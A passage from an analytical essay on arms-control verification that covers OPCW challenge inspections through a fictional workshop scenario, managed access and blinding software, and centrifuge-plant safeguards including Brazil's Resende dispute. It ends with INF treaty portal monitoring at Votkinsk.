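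That month, the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said it was disappointing that nobody had given her staff detailed information. She urged members with evidence to share it, confidentially if necessary, according to The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026). *Soudan* (2026), from Sudan's state news agency, SUNA, presented her remarks as a sign that the accusers had no proof. It also reported that Sudan had offered to receive experts and that the United States had not replied. A challenge inspection would test the accusation and Sudan's willingness to receive experts.

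### Why governments hold back

Analysts have suggested several reasons, mostly inferred from what governments did. No government has published a record of its decision not to request a challenge inspection.

A state that requests an inspection may have to accept one in retaliation. The United States has particular reason to worry, since Cuba has accused it of violating the treaty at its naval base in Guantánamo Bay. Asada points out that if Cuba requested an inspection there, the United States would have to admit the team and Cuba, as the host, would have to help. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The treaty contains no such exception, so a president who used this power would put the United States in breach of the treaty.

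Greengarden suggests that several states could share the risk by making a joint request, and predicts that the Council would block any retaliatory request as frivolous. That prediction is doubtful, because blocking a request would take 31 votes whether it came from Syria or the United States.

Requesting a challenge inspection can expose intelligence sources, because the request has to include the information behind it. The accused state could use that information to identify an informer or learn which of its telephones are tapped. Jonathan Tucker, who edited the workshop report, thought this might explain American caution over Iran. That explanation is less persuasive for Sudan, where journalists have published photographs, videos and messages, and the United States says it has shared its assessment with the Sudanese authorities. A government could base a request largely on public material,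 though it might still need secret intelligence to choose the right building.

A challenge inspection that finds nothing may make a guilty state look innocent. Asada argues that this would make it harder for a country such as the United States to justify acting alone. Routine OPCW visits to Barzah found no banned activity, and when the allies bombed the site, critics could cite those findings against them. A government that is sure of its intelligence but unsure of the exact building may therefore prefer not to request an inspection.

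**Great-power protection.** A powerful state can't veto a challenge inspection. Russia currently has no vote on the OPCW Executive Council because it failed to win a seat for 2026–2028, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*. But it could obstruct inspectors on its own territory and veto any penalty in the UN Security Council. It used that veto several times to end the mandate of a UN–OPCW team that had blamed Syria for chemical attacks. An accuser may reasonably doubt that it would gain much from a damning report.

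**Other ways to investigate.** In 2014 the Director-General set up a fact-finding mission to examine reports of attacks in Syria and a separate team to check Syria's declaration. Both worked with the Syrian government's consent. Trapp believes that governments avoided the treaty's formal procedures because the political risks looked too high and because a failed first attempt could have damaged the procedures.

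One drawback of relying on consent was that member states never negotiated terms of reference for the two teams, which made it easier for Syria and Russia to accuse them of bias. Inquiries into attacks also serve a different purpose from challenge inspections. They can establish that someone used chlorine in a particular town, but they seldom take inspectors to the place where the cylinders were filled.

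A lack of money has recently become a further obstacle. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its dues, and it planned to pause operations in December. The shortfall makes a first request less likely now, though it can't explain why no state made one in the previous 28 years.

The best evidence for weighing these explanations comes from a special procedure for Syria. In 2013 the Council instructed OPCW staff to inspect any further site that a member state linked to the Syrian weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted or the states concerned settled the matter by talking. The Council could not stop such a visit, yet Trapp reports that no state ever used this procedure either. Fear of losing a vote therefore can't be the main reason states hold back. Fear of retaliation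 is also a weaker explanation here, because Syria could not use the procedure against its accusers, though it could still have requested an ordinary challenge inspection.

A better explanation for the Syrian case is that governments doubted an inspection would find anything and had less confrontational methods available. A more general difficulty may be that the governments with the best intelligence tend to have the most military secrets of their own, while those with little to hide rarely know which building to inspect. Because governments may be reluctant to request inspections, some proposals for AI labs would have agreed events trigger an inspection automatically, so that nobody has to make an accusation.

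### Whether an unused right still deters

The OPCW calls challenge inspections a key deterrent, and there is a good case that they can deter violations even if no one requests one. A violator can't be sure of keeping its secret, and any one of more than 190 other members could have inspectors sent within days. It therefore has to keep its hidden plant ready for inspection at all times, which costs money and limits what it can do.

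British officials took the opposite view in 2000, arguing that inspections would deter better if states used them regularly where they had serious concerns. Participants in the debate that Tucker described in 2002 feared that the right to request them would lose all credibility if it stayed unused much longer.

An extension of the earlier model of notice and access shows what they disagree about. Let q be the chance that some state requests an inspection of a violator's site, and p the chance that the inspectors then detect the violation. The chance of being caught is q × p, and cheating leaves the violator worse off on average if:

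q × p > G/(G + F)

As before, G is the gain from cheating undetected and F is the loss if someone finds out. If F is four times G, the violator must face at least a 20 percent chance of being caught to be deterred. If an inspection would succeed 60 percent of the time (p = 0.6), q has to be more than one in three. Better inspectors and shorter notice can raise p, but even a perfect inspection would not deter this violator if q were below one in five.

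Nobody knows what value of q a government considering a violation has in mind. If it judges by the past, it will notice that the accusations against Iran, Syria, Russia and Sudan produced no requests, but if it thinks mainly about the rules, it may see that a single angry neighbour could request an inspection at any time. Syria used chemical weapons repeatedly after it joined the treaty, which supports those who doubt that the right to request an inspection deters violations. This doesn't prove that the right had no effect, because Syria might have built or kept more weapons without it.

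Some proposals aim to make the first request less dramatic. In 2000, South Africa suggested that members create a technical visit, less political than a challenge inspection, for cases in which a state is only unsure what is happening at a site. Asada proposes that a state request an inspection of a friendly country over a minor technical question, which would need no change to the treaty and might make later requests seem normal. Europe's agreements on military transparency offer a precedent. A 1986 agreement required a state to give reasons for doubting another's compliance before it could inspect. Inspections became routine, and a 1994 agreement dropped the requirement. A staged request between friends would show that the procedure works, but it might do little to convince a hostile state that it will be inspected too.

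The absence of requests can't settle the argument, because there would be none whether the right deterred everyone or nobody took it seriously. Evidence from inside a weapons programme would be more useful, and Syria may now be able to provide it. Its new government is cooperating with the OPCW, whose staff plan to visit all of the more than 100 suspect sites. Former officials and surviving documents might show whether the programme's managers ever planned for a challenge inspection. If they scattered equipment, kept stocks small or gave up a production line because inspectors might come at short notice, the right deterred something without being used. The British were correct if the managers worried about air strikes and defectors but never about a request for a challenge inspection.

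## Running a challenge inspection at a chemical plant

If the Executive Council doesn't stop a request, inspectors set out for the accused state. Part X of the treaty's verification annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets a deadline for almost every step of the visit but leaves the host and the inspectors to negotiate what the inspectors will see inside.

There has been no real challenge inspection to study, so the evidence about how one would go comes from rehearsals. At the 2002 workshop Tucker reported on, 28 experts from eight countries talked through an inspection of the Chamberlain Facility, an imaginary complex in the imaginary country of Erehwon. Chamberlain makes farm chemicals, covers about 700 acres and has some 50 structures. Erehwon has declared none of the complex's plants to the OPCW.

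The United States suspects that Chamberlain is making chemical weapons. A worker there told an American doctor that it is, and infrared images show unusual activity at night. American intelligence has also overheard two managers arguing on the telephone about a shortage of raw materials, including an ingredient of nerve agent, for a defence ministry order. The inspectors' instructions mention a report by a US citizen and some photographs, but not the telephone call. If Erehwon were innocent, it would therefore have to answer the suspicion without knowing all the evidence behind it.

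### Getting the inspectors there

The OPCW must name the site to the host at least 12 hours before the team lands. The Director-General chooses the inspectors, none of whom may be nationals of the accusing or accused state. The Chamberlain team had 30 members, too many for the seats available on one flight. Four inspectors and an American observer landed at 5 p.m. on a Tuesday, 13 hours after Erehwon received its notice. The other 26 members came on three flights the next day with about six tonnes of equipment.

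A real team could face further delays because many states have not made the standing arrangements the treaty requires. According to the OPCW, in May 2025, 51 of its 193 members had not named an airport for arriving inspectors, and 107 had given no information about the radio frequencies a team could use.

The government gets 12 hours' notice, but the plant may get less. In the United States, according to BIS, the State Department decides when to notify the company, and the notice asks for the company's consent. If the company refuses, officials seek a criminal warrant. If a site has three owners and all of them refuse, officials would need three warrants.

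### Drawing the line around the site

The accusing state proposes a perimeter around the area it wants inspectors to search. The perimeter must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. The host state has 24 hours after the inspection team lands to accept the perimeter or propose an alternative.

An alternative perimeter must contain the whole of the requested perimeter and should stay close to it. The host should show this closeness in at least two of three ways: the alternative does not enclose a much larger area, it runs a short and even distance from the requested perimeter, or part of the requested perimeter is visible from it. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the host's alternative becomes the final perimeter.

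A larger perimeter doesn't exempt any building, since the host must still give access inside the perimeter the accuser requested. But it keeps inspectors further from sensitive buildings while they wait to enter, and it gives a violator more places to hide things. The inspectors have to weigh these drawbacks against spending up to three days arguing over the perimeter.

At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, Erehwon proposed its alternative line, which ran along the far side of the railway, the highway and the river. Within an hour, OPCW headquarters told the team to accept it if the line stayed on the near bank of the river. This was probably sensible, because the change was small and the team wanted to get to the site.

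Erehwon then kept the four inspectors at the airport until their colleagues had landed and its officials had examined the equipment. The treaty permitted this because it allows 36 hours to bring the team to the perimeter. A host that wanted to look cooperative would have let some of the four go ahead to watch the gates. The full team reached Chamberlain at 2 a.m. on Thursday, 33 hours after the first inspectors landed.

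### Watching the exits

The host must start recording the vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours of the inspection team landing. It can use traffic logs, photographs or video. When the inspectors reach the site, they take over the recording, working from a band up to 50 metres wide around the outside of the perimeter.

At Chamberlain, nobody had to record anything for the first 25 hours after Erehwon received notice. For the next 21 hours the only records were Erehwon's own, and the workshop heard that the OPCW did not trust such records. A guilty host therefore had 46 hours to send out trucks before any inspector was at a gate. It may have had longer, because the Council's members had received the request the previous morning and news of it was likely to leak.

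Once in place, inspectors can search departing trucks, though the host may limit what they see. If the host keeps part of a load covered, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the truck has nothing to do with the suspected violation. A compliant plant could cover the customer's name on a drum but let inspectors weigh the drum or test its contents for banned chemicals.

Inspectors may not search people or private cars. During a trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at shift change, and the inspectors concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums. Exit monitoring is therefore much better at stopping a violator from removing bulk chemicals than from removing documents.

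The team can also take air, soil and waste water samples in the band without entering the site. This is particularly useful if the host delays entry, because traces of a chemical in a drain may be harder to remove than a drum of it.

### The wait before entry

The table compares the treaty's limits for an undeclared site with what happened at Chamberlain. Hours are counted from when the first inspectors landed, unless otherwise noted.

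| Step | Treaty limit | Chamberlain |
|---|---|---|
| Host learns the location | At least 12 hours before landing | 13 hours before |
| Host starts recording exits | 12 hours | Not stated |
| Host accepts the perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours | 16 hours |
| Team reaches the perimeter | 36 hours | 33 hours |
| Perimeter dispute ends | 72 hours after the team reaches the site | Settled at 28 hours, before the team left the airport |
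| Team enters the site | 108 hours | 108 hours |
| Inspection ends | 84 hours after it starts, unless the host agrees to more | 192 hours |

The host must let the team in "as soon as possible", and within 108 hours at most. That limit allows 36 hours for reaching the site and 72 for negotiating the perimeter. At Chamberlain the two sides had already agreed on the perimeter, and the briefing on the site's layout and safety rules ended 36 hours after landing, but Erehwon still made the team wait another 72 hours.

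The US Defense Department held that a host has an absolute right to use all 108 hours, though others at the workshop disputed this. A host may need time to find out who owns a site, obtain a map and protect its secrets. But the treaty's wording gives the host no right to use time it doesn't need, and Erehwon cited only the 108-hour limit to justify its delay.

If the host has already declared the site for scheduled chemicals, it must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours and let it in after a briefing of at most three hours, so inspectors can be inside 27 hours after landing. An undeclared site, such as a secret weapons plant, gets four times as long, probably because undeclared sites also include military bases and laboratories that have never prepared for inspectors.

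### What the host may cover

Under managed access, the host must allow inspectors "the greatest degree of access", subject to its constitution, but may protect anything confidential that is unrelated to chemical weapons. The treaty lists several ways to do this, and both sides can agree on others.

Staff can clear documents from offices before inspectors come in. This protects recipes and customer lists, but it also removes the records that would show where a chemical went.

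Shrouding a reactor or a display with a cover hides its design, but inspectors can still see where it stands, roughly how big it is and which pipes run into it.

Staff can log off computers and switch off the instruments that show temperatures and flow rates. Inspectors may lose little as a result, because in 2002 the OPCW did not recruit specialists in searching computers and its teams relied mainly on records that staff could show them.

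**Limiting sample analysis.** The host can insist that a test show only whether listed chemicals, or the substances they break down into, are present.

**Random selection.** Inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms within a building, and the rest stay closed.

**Entry by one inspector.** In exceptional cases the host can admit a single inspector to a sensitive area. At a pilot plant, which tests new processes on a small scale, the team might wait at the door while one member walks through. Fewer people learn the secret, but the rest of the team has to rely on that inspector's judgement.

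A host that uses any of these measures must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. The treaty suggests lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It also forbids hosts from using secrecy to conceal a breach.

The table shows how an honest manager at Chamberlain might have applied this. The choices are illustrative, though several follow suggestions from the treaty or the workshop.

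| Part of the site | What to shield | What to offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Offices | Prices, customers and herbicide recipes | Purchase and stock records for every raw material that could go into nerve agent |
| Control room | Live temperatures and flow rates | Shift logs and overtime sheets that account for the activity at night |
| Pilot plant | The design of a new reactor | A partly lifted cover, and a walk-through by one chemical engineer |
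| Research laboratory | Papers and experiments from confidential work | A look into every room before inspectors choose some to search |
| Waste drums | The full list of ingredients | A test of the drums that reports only listed chemicals |
| Waste treatment plant | Little or nothing | Open access, since it is the one part that normally runs all night |

The last row matters because the infrared images were part of the American case. If the heat came from the waste treatment plant, Erehwon might have settled that part of the suspicion on the first morning by showing the plant's logs. Erehwon could not have known that the managers' telephone call needed explaining, but a complete account of its raw materials would have addressed it too.

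Inspectors can't force entry, even if the host offers no alternative. They must assess in their report how much access and cooperation they received and how far this allowed them to do their job. The report goes to every member state, and the Council can recommend action, but no penalty follows automatically.

After a routine inspection, the OPCW can record an "uncertainty" if the company withholds records or inspectors could not see enough to rule out Schedule 1 chemicals. Such findings are very rare and suggest to other members that the whole country may be breaking the treaty. A British company that denies inspectors enough access can also be prosecuted, according to UKNA.

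### When random selection works

On the third day of the inspection, Erehwon's officials said Chamberlain's research laboratory was doing confidential government work. Inspectors could enter only five of its 15 rooms, chosen at random by room number. All five were empty and dimly lit. On the way out, the team leader noticed what looked like a high-security area and asked to see it. The officials refused because it was not among the chosen rooms.

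How much a random search reveals depends on how widely a violator has spread the evidence. Suppose that k of N rooms contain evidence, and inspectors open n rooms and recognise any evidence inside. Let C(N, n) stand for the number of ways to choose n rooms from N. The chance of finding something is:

1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

If one of 15 rooms holds evidence, inspectors who open five rooms have a 33 percent chance of finding it. If three rooms hold evidence, they have a 74 percent chance of finding at least some of it. When only one room holds evidence, inspectors need to open 14 of the 15 to have at least a 90 percent chance of finding it.

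Random selection works much better for storage sites than for laboratories, because a militarily useful stockpile is hard to fit into one bunker, while a chemist can develop a nerve agent in a single laboratory. Suppose that a depot has 30 identical bunkers and 10 contain chemical shells. Inspectors who open six at random have a 93 percent chance of finding some shells, and the other 24 bunkers stay closed.

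Workshop participants reached a similar view without doing the calculation. They thought random selection worked best for spaces that look the same and serve the same purpose, and was probably wrong for the Chamberlain laboratory. Several said the team should have walked through the whole building with the doors open and then picked five rooms to search closely. The treaty's wording supports them, since it refers to buildings of the inspectors' "choice" and applies the same principle to the inside of a building. If the team had chosen this way, it would probably have picked the high-security area first.

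The empty rooms were also informative, because Erehwon had justified its restrictions by citing confidential work in the building. Inspectors could reasonably have asked where that work was being done.

### Testing a sample without learning the recipe

Inspectors' main instrument is a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer. The chromatograph separates a mixture into its components, and the spectrometer measures the masses of each component's molecules and their fragments. A computer can then compare the resulting pattern with those of known chemicals. According to *Sampling and Analysis*, a guide from the OPCW's laboratory, the instrument can usually detect a chemical at a few parts per million.

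That sensitivity worries companies because a full analysis of a herbicide sample, which might contain 40 compounds, could identify the product's ingredients, its impurities and traces of whatever the plant made before. *A Data Analysis Routine to Protect Confidential Information During GC-MS Analysis* (McGuire and Martin, 1997) describes software that protects information unrelated to the inspection.

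The OPCW's version, called blinding software, compares the sample with a restricted database and reports only matches with chemicals relevant to the treaty. If none of the 40 compounds in the herbicide is in the database, the inspectors learn only that there was no match. In 2002 the software had five levels, each withholding more than the last. The highest reported whether a Schedule 1 chemical was present but not which one.

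One weakness of blinding is that the software can't report a new agent that is missing from its database, even though the treaty's ban covers new agents too. The full database has data on more than 5,000 scheduled chemicals. The OPCW has also worked to obtain data on relevant unscheduled chemicals, after its scientific advisers said it needed this data. Mathews notes that the advisers had recommended adding some that could be used in chemical warfare. Even so, inspectors would have to send a suspected new agent to an outside laboratory for a full analysis.

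The chemist also can't check the computer's judgement. At the highest level of blinding, the chemist can't tell whether a match is exact or partial, or even whether the machine is working. A false alarm could cause an international scandal over an innocent plant, so blinding can harm the company that asked for it. A yes-or-no result also doesn't give the quantity, which inspectors need to tell whether someone has diverted a legal chemical.

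Workshop participants suggested that inspectors offer to run every analysis in front of the host instead of blinding the results. This would reassure a host that feared a rigged test, but it would not stop the inspectors from seeing the ingredients. As a compromise, the inspectors could start with a blinded test, check the machine with a known sample, and run a fuller analysis only if there is a match or the check fails. They would need to bring a second machine, because they couldn't easily change the level of blinding on the first.

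A shortage of time restricts sampling as much as secrecy does. The equipment takes four to six hours to set up, and the OPCW estimated in 2002 that a team could collect and analyse only five to seven samples on site during a challenge inspection. Inspectors who want results before they leave should take samples at least 48 hours before the inspection ends. At Chamberlain, that deadline was 5 p.m. on the second day.

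On the fourth and last day, the team asked to sample some drums of what looked like chemical waste. Erehwon refused and offered a blinded test of waste water from the treatment plant instead. The test found no Schedule 1 chemicals. The waste water was a poor substitute, because the treatment plant also took waste from other factories and the contents of the drums might never have passed through it. If the inspectors had asked on the first day, they could have spent the next three pressing for a blinded test of the drums.

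### What trial inspections taught

Britain started rehearsing challenge inspections while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty. In November 1990, a defence minister told Parliament that officials had completed six practice inspections at government-owned sites over two years (Hansard 1990). They wanted to test whether Britain could prove its compliance and still protect military secrets. Britain had given its results to the other negotiators that July in *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990).

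For later trials, CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*, a catalogue of British papers, lists reports from 1991 on two joint inspections with Germany and on practice inspections at civil chemical plants.

At the 2002 workshop, John Walker, a Foreign Office official, summarised the lessons from the British trials at government sites. The most important was that no building was too sensitive to allow some form of access. Because the trials included sensitive defence sites, this is good evidence against a host's claim that a whole building must be off limits. It is weaker evidence that inspectors would see enough, because a glance through a doorway counts as some form of access.

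Host staff who didn't know an answer did better to find out than to guess, because a wrong answer looked like a lie. Being open about ordinary matters earned the inspectors' trust, which helped when the host needed to protect something. But when hosts seemed too helpful, inspectors suspected the hosts were steering them. Walker advised the two sides to meet twice a day to deal with problems before they grew.

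Inspectors needed to choose their targets early, follow paper trails and look for things that didn't fit the host's account. Walker also warned them not to let the use of equipment dominate the inspection.

One British exercise showed how a host can damage its own case. The person playing the accusing state's observer had a list of intelligence to collect and pursued it energetically, so the hosts confined the observer to a small room for the whole inspection. The observer then called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information. The hosts had reason for concern, because an observer works for the accusing state and, unlike the inspectors, is not bound by the treaty's confidentiality rules. But an escorted tour of the less sensitive areas, with regular briefings, would have protected their secrets with less damage to their case.

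By 2002 at least eight countries had held trial challenge inspections, all with teams of about ten. Tucker doubted that these revealed much about organising a visit to a large site, and the working hours support that doubt. Each inspector would spend eight hours a day inspecting, eight on reports and other support work, and eight resting, so a team of ten would have only three or four people inspecting at any moment. Chamberlain had two gates that needed two people each around the clock, so a team of that size would have had nobody left to go inside.

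With 30 inspectors, about ten would be inspecting at once and six could enter the buildings. If those six stayed together, they would average about 100 minutes for each of the 50 structures, so they would have to split up. Each group would need an escort, a note-taker and perhaps an interpreter. In a trial in Brazil, some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75 percent of what they heard.

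Trials also can't show how a guilty government would behave, because the hosts wanted to learn how to pass an inspection and had no real weapons programme to lose.

### Telling shielding from obstruction

A cover looks the same whatever it hides, so inspectors learn more from any check the host offers in place of a direct view. Such a check is useful if a compliant plant would pass it and a plant violating the treaty would probably fail.

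Suppose inspectors think there is a 30 percent chance that Chamberlain is making nerve agent. They consider three checks that an innocent plant would always pass. For the room search, the chance that a guilty plant would also pass is known if the evidence is in one room. The chances for the other two checks are made up.

| Check | Chance that a guilty plant passes | Remaining suspicion after a pass |
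|---|---|---|
| Blinded test of waste water | 90% | 28% |
| Search of five random rooms out of 15 | 67% | 22% |
| Blinded test of the suspect drums | 10% | 4% |

Erehwon refused the drum test, which could nearly have settled the matter, and allowed two checks that would barely change the inspectors' minds. The drum test would have protected the plant's recipes just as well as the waste water test, since both used the same software. A host that refuses a more revealing but equally private check needs to give a good reason.

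A host can use the pre-inspection briefing to point out sensitive equipment, documents and areas that have nothing to do with the accusation. Inspectors are more likely to believe a claim of secrecy made then, with a specific reason, than one first made when they try to enter an area. Covering one reactor is also easier to justify than closing a whole corridor. UKNA warns companies to use managed access sparingly, because routine use will make inspectors suspicious and lead to more requests for information.

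A host can obstruct an inspection while appearing to help. Erehwon sent Chamberlain's workers home for the whole inspection, saying this would make it easier for inspectors to move around. But the inspectors then had only the site manager to interview, and they had to wait to enter several buildings because the keys were hard to find. An honest host might reduce production for safety, but it would keep the plant managers, laboratory heads and storekeepers on site.

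Even a clear pattern of obstruction doesn't prove a violation. In trial inspections, some of the least informative briefings were at American military sites, where officials tended to reveal as little as they could. Those sites had secrets to protect, and their staff may simply have been more used to refusing questions than answering them. Inspectors should therefore record what they asked for, what the host said and what it offered, and let the Council judge the motive.

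Workshop participants expected a real violator to refuse entry to a building full of chemical shells, because refusal would do it less political damage than discovery. They thought inspectors could realistically hope for at most a hint of a violation, a "whiff of cordite". The team's strongest evidence may then be its record of where it was and wasn't allowed to go.

The team must leave the country promptly after finishing at the site and submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base. The host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection, and the Director-General receives the finished version within 30.

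In the workshop's scenario, the Chamberlain team reported that it had gained some access to every structure, found no Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals and left with unresolved ambiguities. Erehwon's deputy foreign minister told the Council that the accusation was frivolous and demanded compensation from the United States. With a careful list of the refusals, the Americans could have replied that the inspectors had found nothing in the places they saw, but that Erehwon had kept them out of the high-security area and away from the drums.

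## Standing arrangements at uranium enrichment and missile plants

The Chamberlain team waited 108 hours to enter the plant and then had to bargain over individual rooms and drums. When inspectors will visit the same plant for years, the two sides can settle such questions once, in terms written for that plant. Some uranium enrichment plants are inspected this way, as two missile factories were under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

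### What a centrifuge hall reveals

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors commonly use fuel with 3 to 5 percent, and weapons designers want about 90 percent. To raise the percentage, an enrichment plant turns uranium into a gas and spins it in tall cylinders called centrifuges, which separate the lighter molecules from the heavier ones. Each centrifuge raises the percentage only slightly, so operators pipe many together into a cascade, where each stage feeds the next.

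A visitor to the centrifuge hall can count the machines, estimate their height and width, and see how the pipes connect them. An expert could use this to estimate how much each machine produces, which would interest both competitors and governments that want a bomb. Boyer (2014), a Los Alamos engineer, notes in the lecture slides *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* that few countries had the technology until a smuggling network that began in Pakistan spread it.

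At a plant declared to make reactor fuel, inspectors have to rule out three kinds of cheating. The operator might enrich uranium beyond the declared level, remove some of the declared uranium, or run undeclared uranium through the machines and take the product away. Inspectors can look for missing uranium without entering the machine hall, by weighing the cylinders that hold the gas and measuring their contents. But undeclared uranium never appears in the records, so the plant's accounts would balance even if the operator were enriching it. Ruling that out requires checking where the pipes go.

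Inspectors may not have long to notice a change. Enriching uranium to 3.5 percent takes about 63 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Boyer estimated in 2014 that Iran's plant at Natanz could turn its stock of reactor-grade uranium into material for one weapon in 117 days. The first 104 days would bring it to about 19 percent, and the last two steps would take 13 days. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to detect the production of enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon, which it sets at 25 kg of uranium-235, within a month.

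### Unannounced visits on an agreed route

Between 1980 and 1983, countries with centrifuge technology worked out an answer with the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate, in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. The countries included the United States and the three behind the enrichment company Urenco: Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. The participants compared inspection plans that gave different degrees of access to the cascades. A negotiator interviewed for a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory training series recalled looking for a "palatable" approach. The negotiator dated these talks to 1985, so bargaining over the details probably continued after the project ended.

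At uranium enrichment plants below a certain size, inspectors may ask to enter the cascade hall 4 to 12 times a year, on random dates and at random hours. The operator must admit them within two hours, and they follow a route that both sides have agreed in advance. This arrangement is called limited-frequency unannounced access.

The fixed route helps both the operator and the inspectors. The operator knows which machines the inspectors will pass and can shield sensitive parts permanently, instead of rushing to cover them after each request. The inspectors see the same pipes every time, so they can notice if someone has moved one. In two hours, the operator can put away documents and tools, but probably can't rebuild a cascade and hide the work.

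How much protection this gives depends on how long the cheating lasts. If v visits a year fall at random, the chance that at least one takes place during an operation lasting D days is:

1 − exp(−v × D/365)

The table applies this to Boyer's Natanz estimate, as if the plant were under such a regime.

| Operation | 4 visits a year | 12 visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor grade to weapons grade (117 days) | 72% | 98% |
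| About 19 percent to weapons grade (13 days) | 13% | 35% |

The visits work well against a plant that starts from reactor fuel, if the inspectors recognise what they see, but badly against one that already has a stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent. Boyer also lists an annual stocktaking and up to 11 monthly inspections of the uranium entering and leaving. These could reveal missing cylinders, but a cheat can plan around inspections it expects.

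### Wiping surfaces for traces

Inspectors can also take environmental swipe samples. They wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory, which looks for uranium particles and measures their enrichment. An operator who claims never to have exceeded 5 percent would have to explain a particle at 60 percent. Particles can remain after the operator has restored the pipes, so sampling can detect a violation that took place between visits. In the earlier model of notice and access, it raises T, which is how long evidence lasts.

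Swipe sampling protects commercial secrets fairly well, since a particle shows what the plant has made but little about how its centrifuges work. But second-hand equipment may carry particles from its previous owner, so inspectors need to know the site's history before they accuse anyone. Swipes also can't expose undeclared production of ordinary reactor-grade uranium, because those particles look the same as the declared ones.

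Article 7 of the Additional Protocol provides for managed access at the extra places the protocol opens to inspectors. A state can ask for it to protect commercially sensitive information, stop the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons, or meet safety and security rules. The arrangements must still let the IAEA do what it needs to give credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Britain's version, published by the UK government (2024), also refers to the agency's duty to take every precaution to protect the commercial and industrial secrets it learns.

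Article 7 also lets a state tell the IAEA in its declaration which places may need managed access, giving both sides time to find another way to check. However, the article doesn't specify who decides whether an assurance is credible if they disagree.

Talks can begin before construction. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard inspection agreement for countries without nuclear weapons, must send the IAEA preliminary designs as soon as it decides to build a nuclear plant. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* encourages designers to plan for inspections at that stage. Planning this early can avoid expensive changes later.

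### Brazil's panels

Brazil and the IAEA came into conflict over what inspectors could see at the enrichment plant Brazil was building at Resende, west of Rio de Janeiro. In April 2004 inspectors found many of the centrifuge components hidden from view. According to the Arms Control Association, the inspectors could only inspect the surrounding area and monitor uranium arriving and leaving. Brazil had not signed the Additional Protocol, so the protocol's Article 7 did not apply, and the dispute concerned Brazil's older safeguards agreement.

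Brazil said its centrifuges were a new design that it had to protect from industrial competitors. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites* reported that officials argued the rules did not require Brazil to disclose every detail of the process. They offered other checks instead. A senior diplomat quoted in *Brazil Shielding Uranium Facility*, a 2004 newspaper report, said the IAEA was free to run sensitive tests on the area around the centrifuges and on the uranium entering and leaving them.

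In a note reported by Agência Brasil's *Foreign Ministry releases note on uranium plant* (2004), the foreign ministry also stressed that Brazil's constitution allows only peaceful nuclear work and that the country had complied with inspections since 1994. A good record may justify more patience with a host, but inspectors can't use it to determine where a plant's pipes lead.

The critics' main objection, made in the Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, was that with a screen in place, inspectors could not easily be sure that nobody had connected the centrifuges to a hidden supply of uranium. Brazil's offer to let them measure everything entering and leaving would not settle this, because they could measure only the flows they knew about. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) added that the IAEA already carried out such inspections at ten other centrifuge plants. This weakened Brazil's claim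 to need an exception, since those plants had designs to protect too.

Others suspected that the panels hid the origin of the design. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* describes persistent rumours that Brazil had covertly acquired a design from Urenco or Pakistan, although its science minister called the technology entirely Brazilian. If the rumours were true, the commercial argument was partly a pretext, but that would not mean Brazil was making a bomb. Brazil would have wanted to cover the machines either way, to avoid embarrassment over an acquired design or to protect one of its own.

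In October Brazil offered a compromise that would let inspectors see the pipes and valves while panels continued to hide other parts of the centrifuges. Inspectors visited for three days that month and returned on 16 November. By late November Brazil's science minister said the IAEA had verified the plant's design, but the IAEA's spokeswoman said the agency was still assessing how to inspect the plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reported in January that the two sides had since reached an agreement. Brazil opened the plant in May 2006.

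The compromise was good because it gave inspectors access to the parts of the plant where the suspected violations would be visible. A secret supply of uranium has to enter through a pipe, and rearranging a cascade means changing its pipes or valves. Inspectors could look for both without seeing the shape of the machines. They could also measure the declared uranium and test the surroundings. But they lost a direct view of the centrifuges, which would have helped them judge how much the plant could produce and whether its declared output was plausible.

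The timing also favoured a settlement because the dispute was delaying a plant that Brazil wanted to start. This gave Brazil a reason to offer more, while the IAEA could wait without worrying about what the cascades were making. Inspectors would have been in a much weaker position if Brazil had put up the panels around a working plant.

### Living at the gate of a missile factory

The 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25, which a factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, was still assembling. The two had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters on similar railcars. The clearest differences were inside the canisters, where the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed in length by 20 cm.

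American inspectors therefore needed to know what was in each canister, but they didn't have to see anyone build a missile. Under the treaty, up to 30 of them could live beside the factory, patrol its fence and watch its exits day and night for up to 13 years, but they could not go inside. The first 24 arrived in July 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a copy of the official American history.

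The inspection protocol, in the treaty text at the Reagan Library (1987), set the terms in unusual detail:

- Every vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, or its longest stage, had to leave through one gate, with at most one road and one railway line.
- Sensors covered the other exits, of which there could be no more than two.
- Inspectors could weigh and measure vehicles, but had to let them go if they were too small or too light to hold such a missile or stage.
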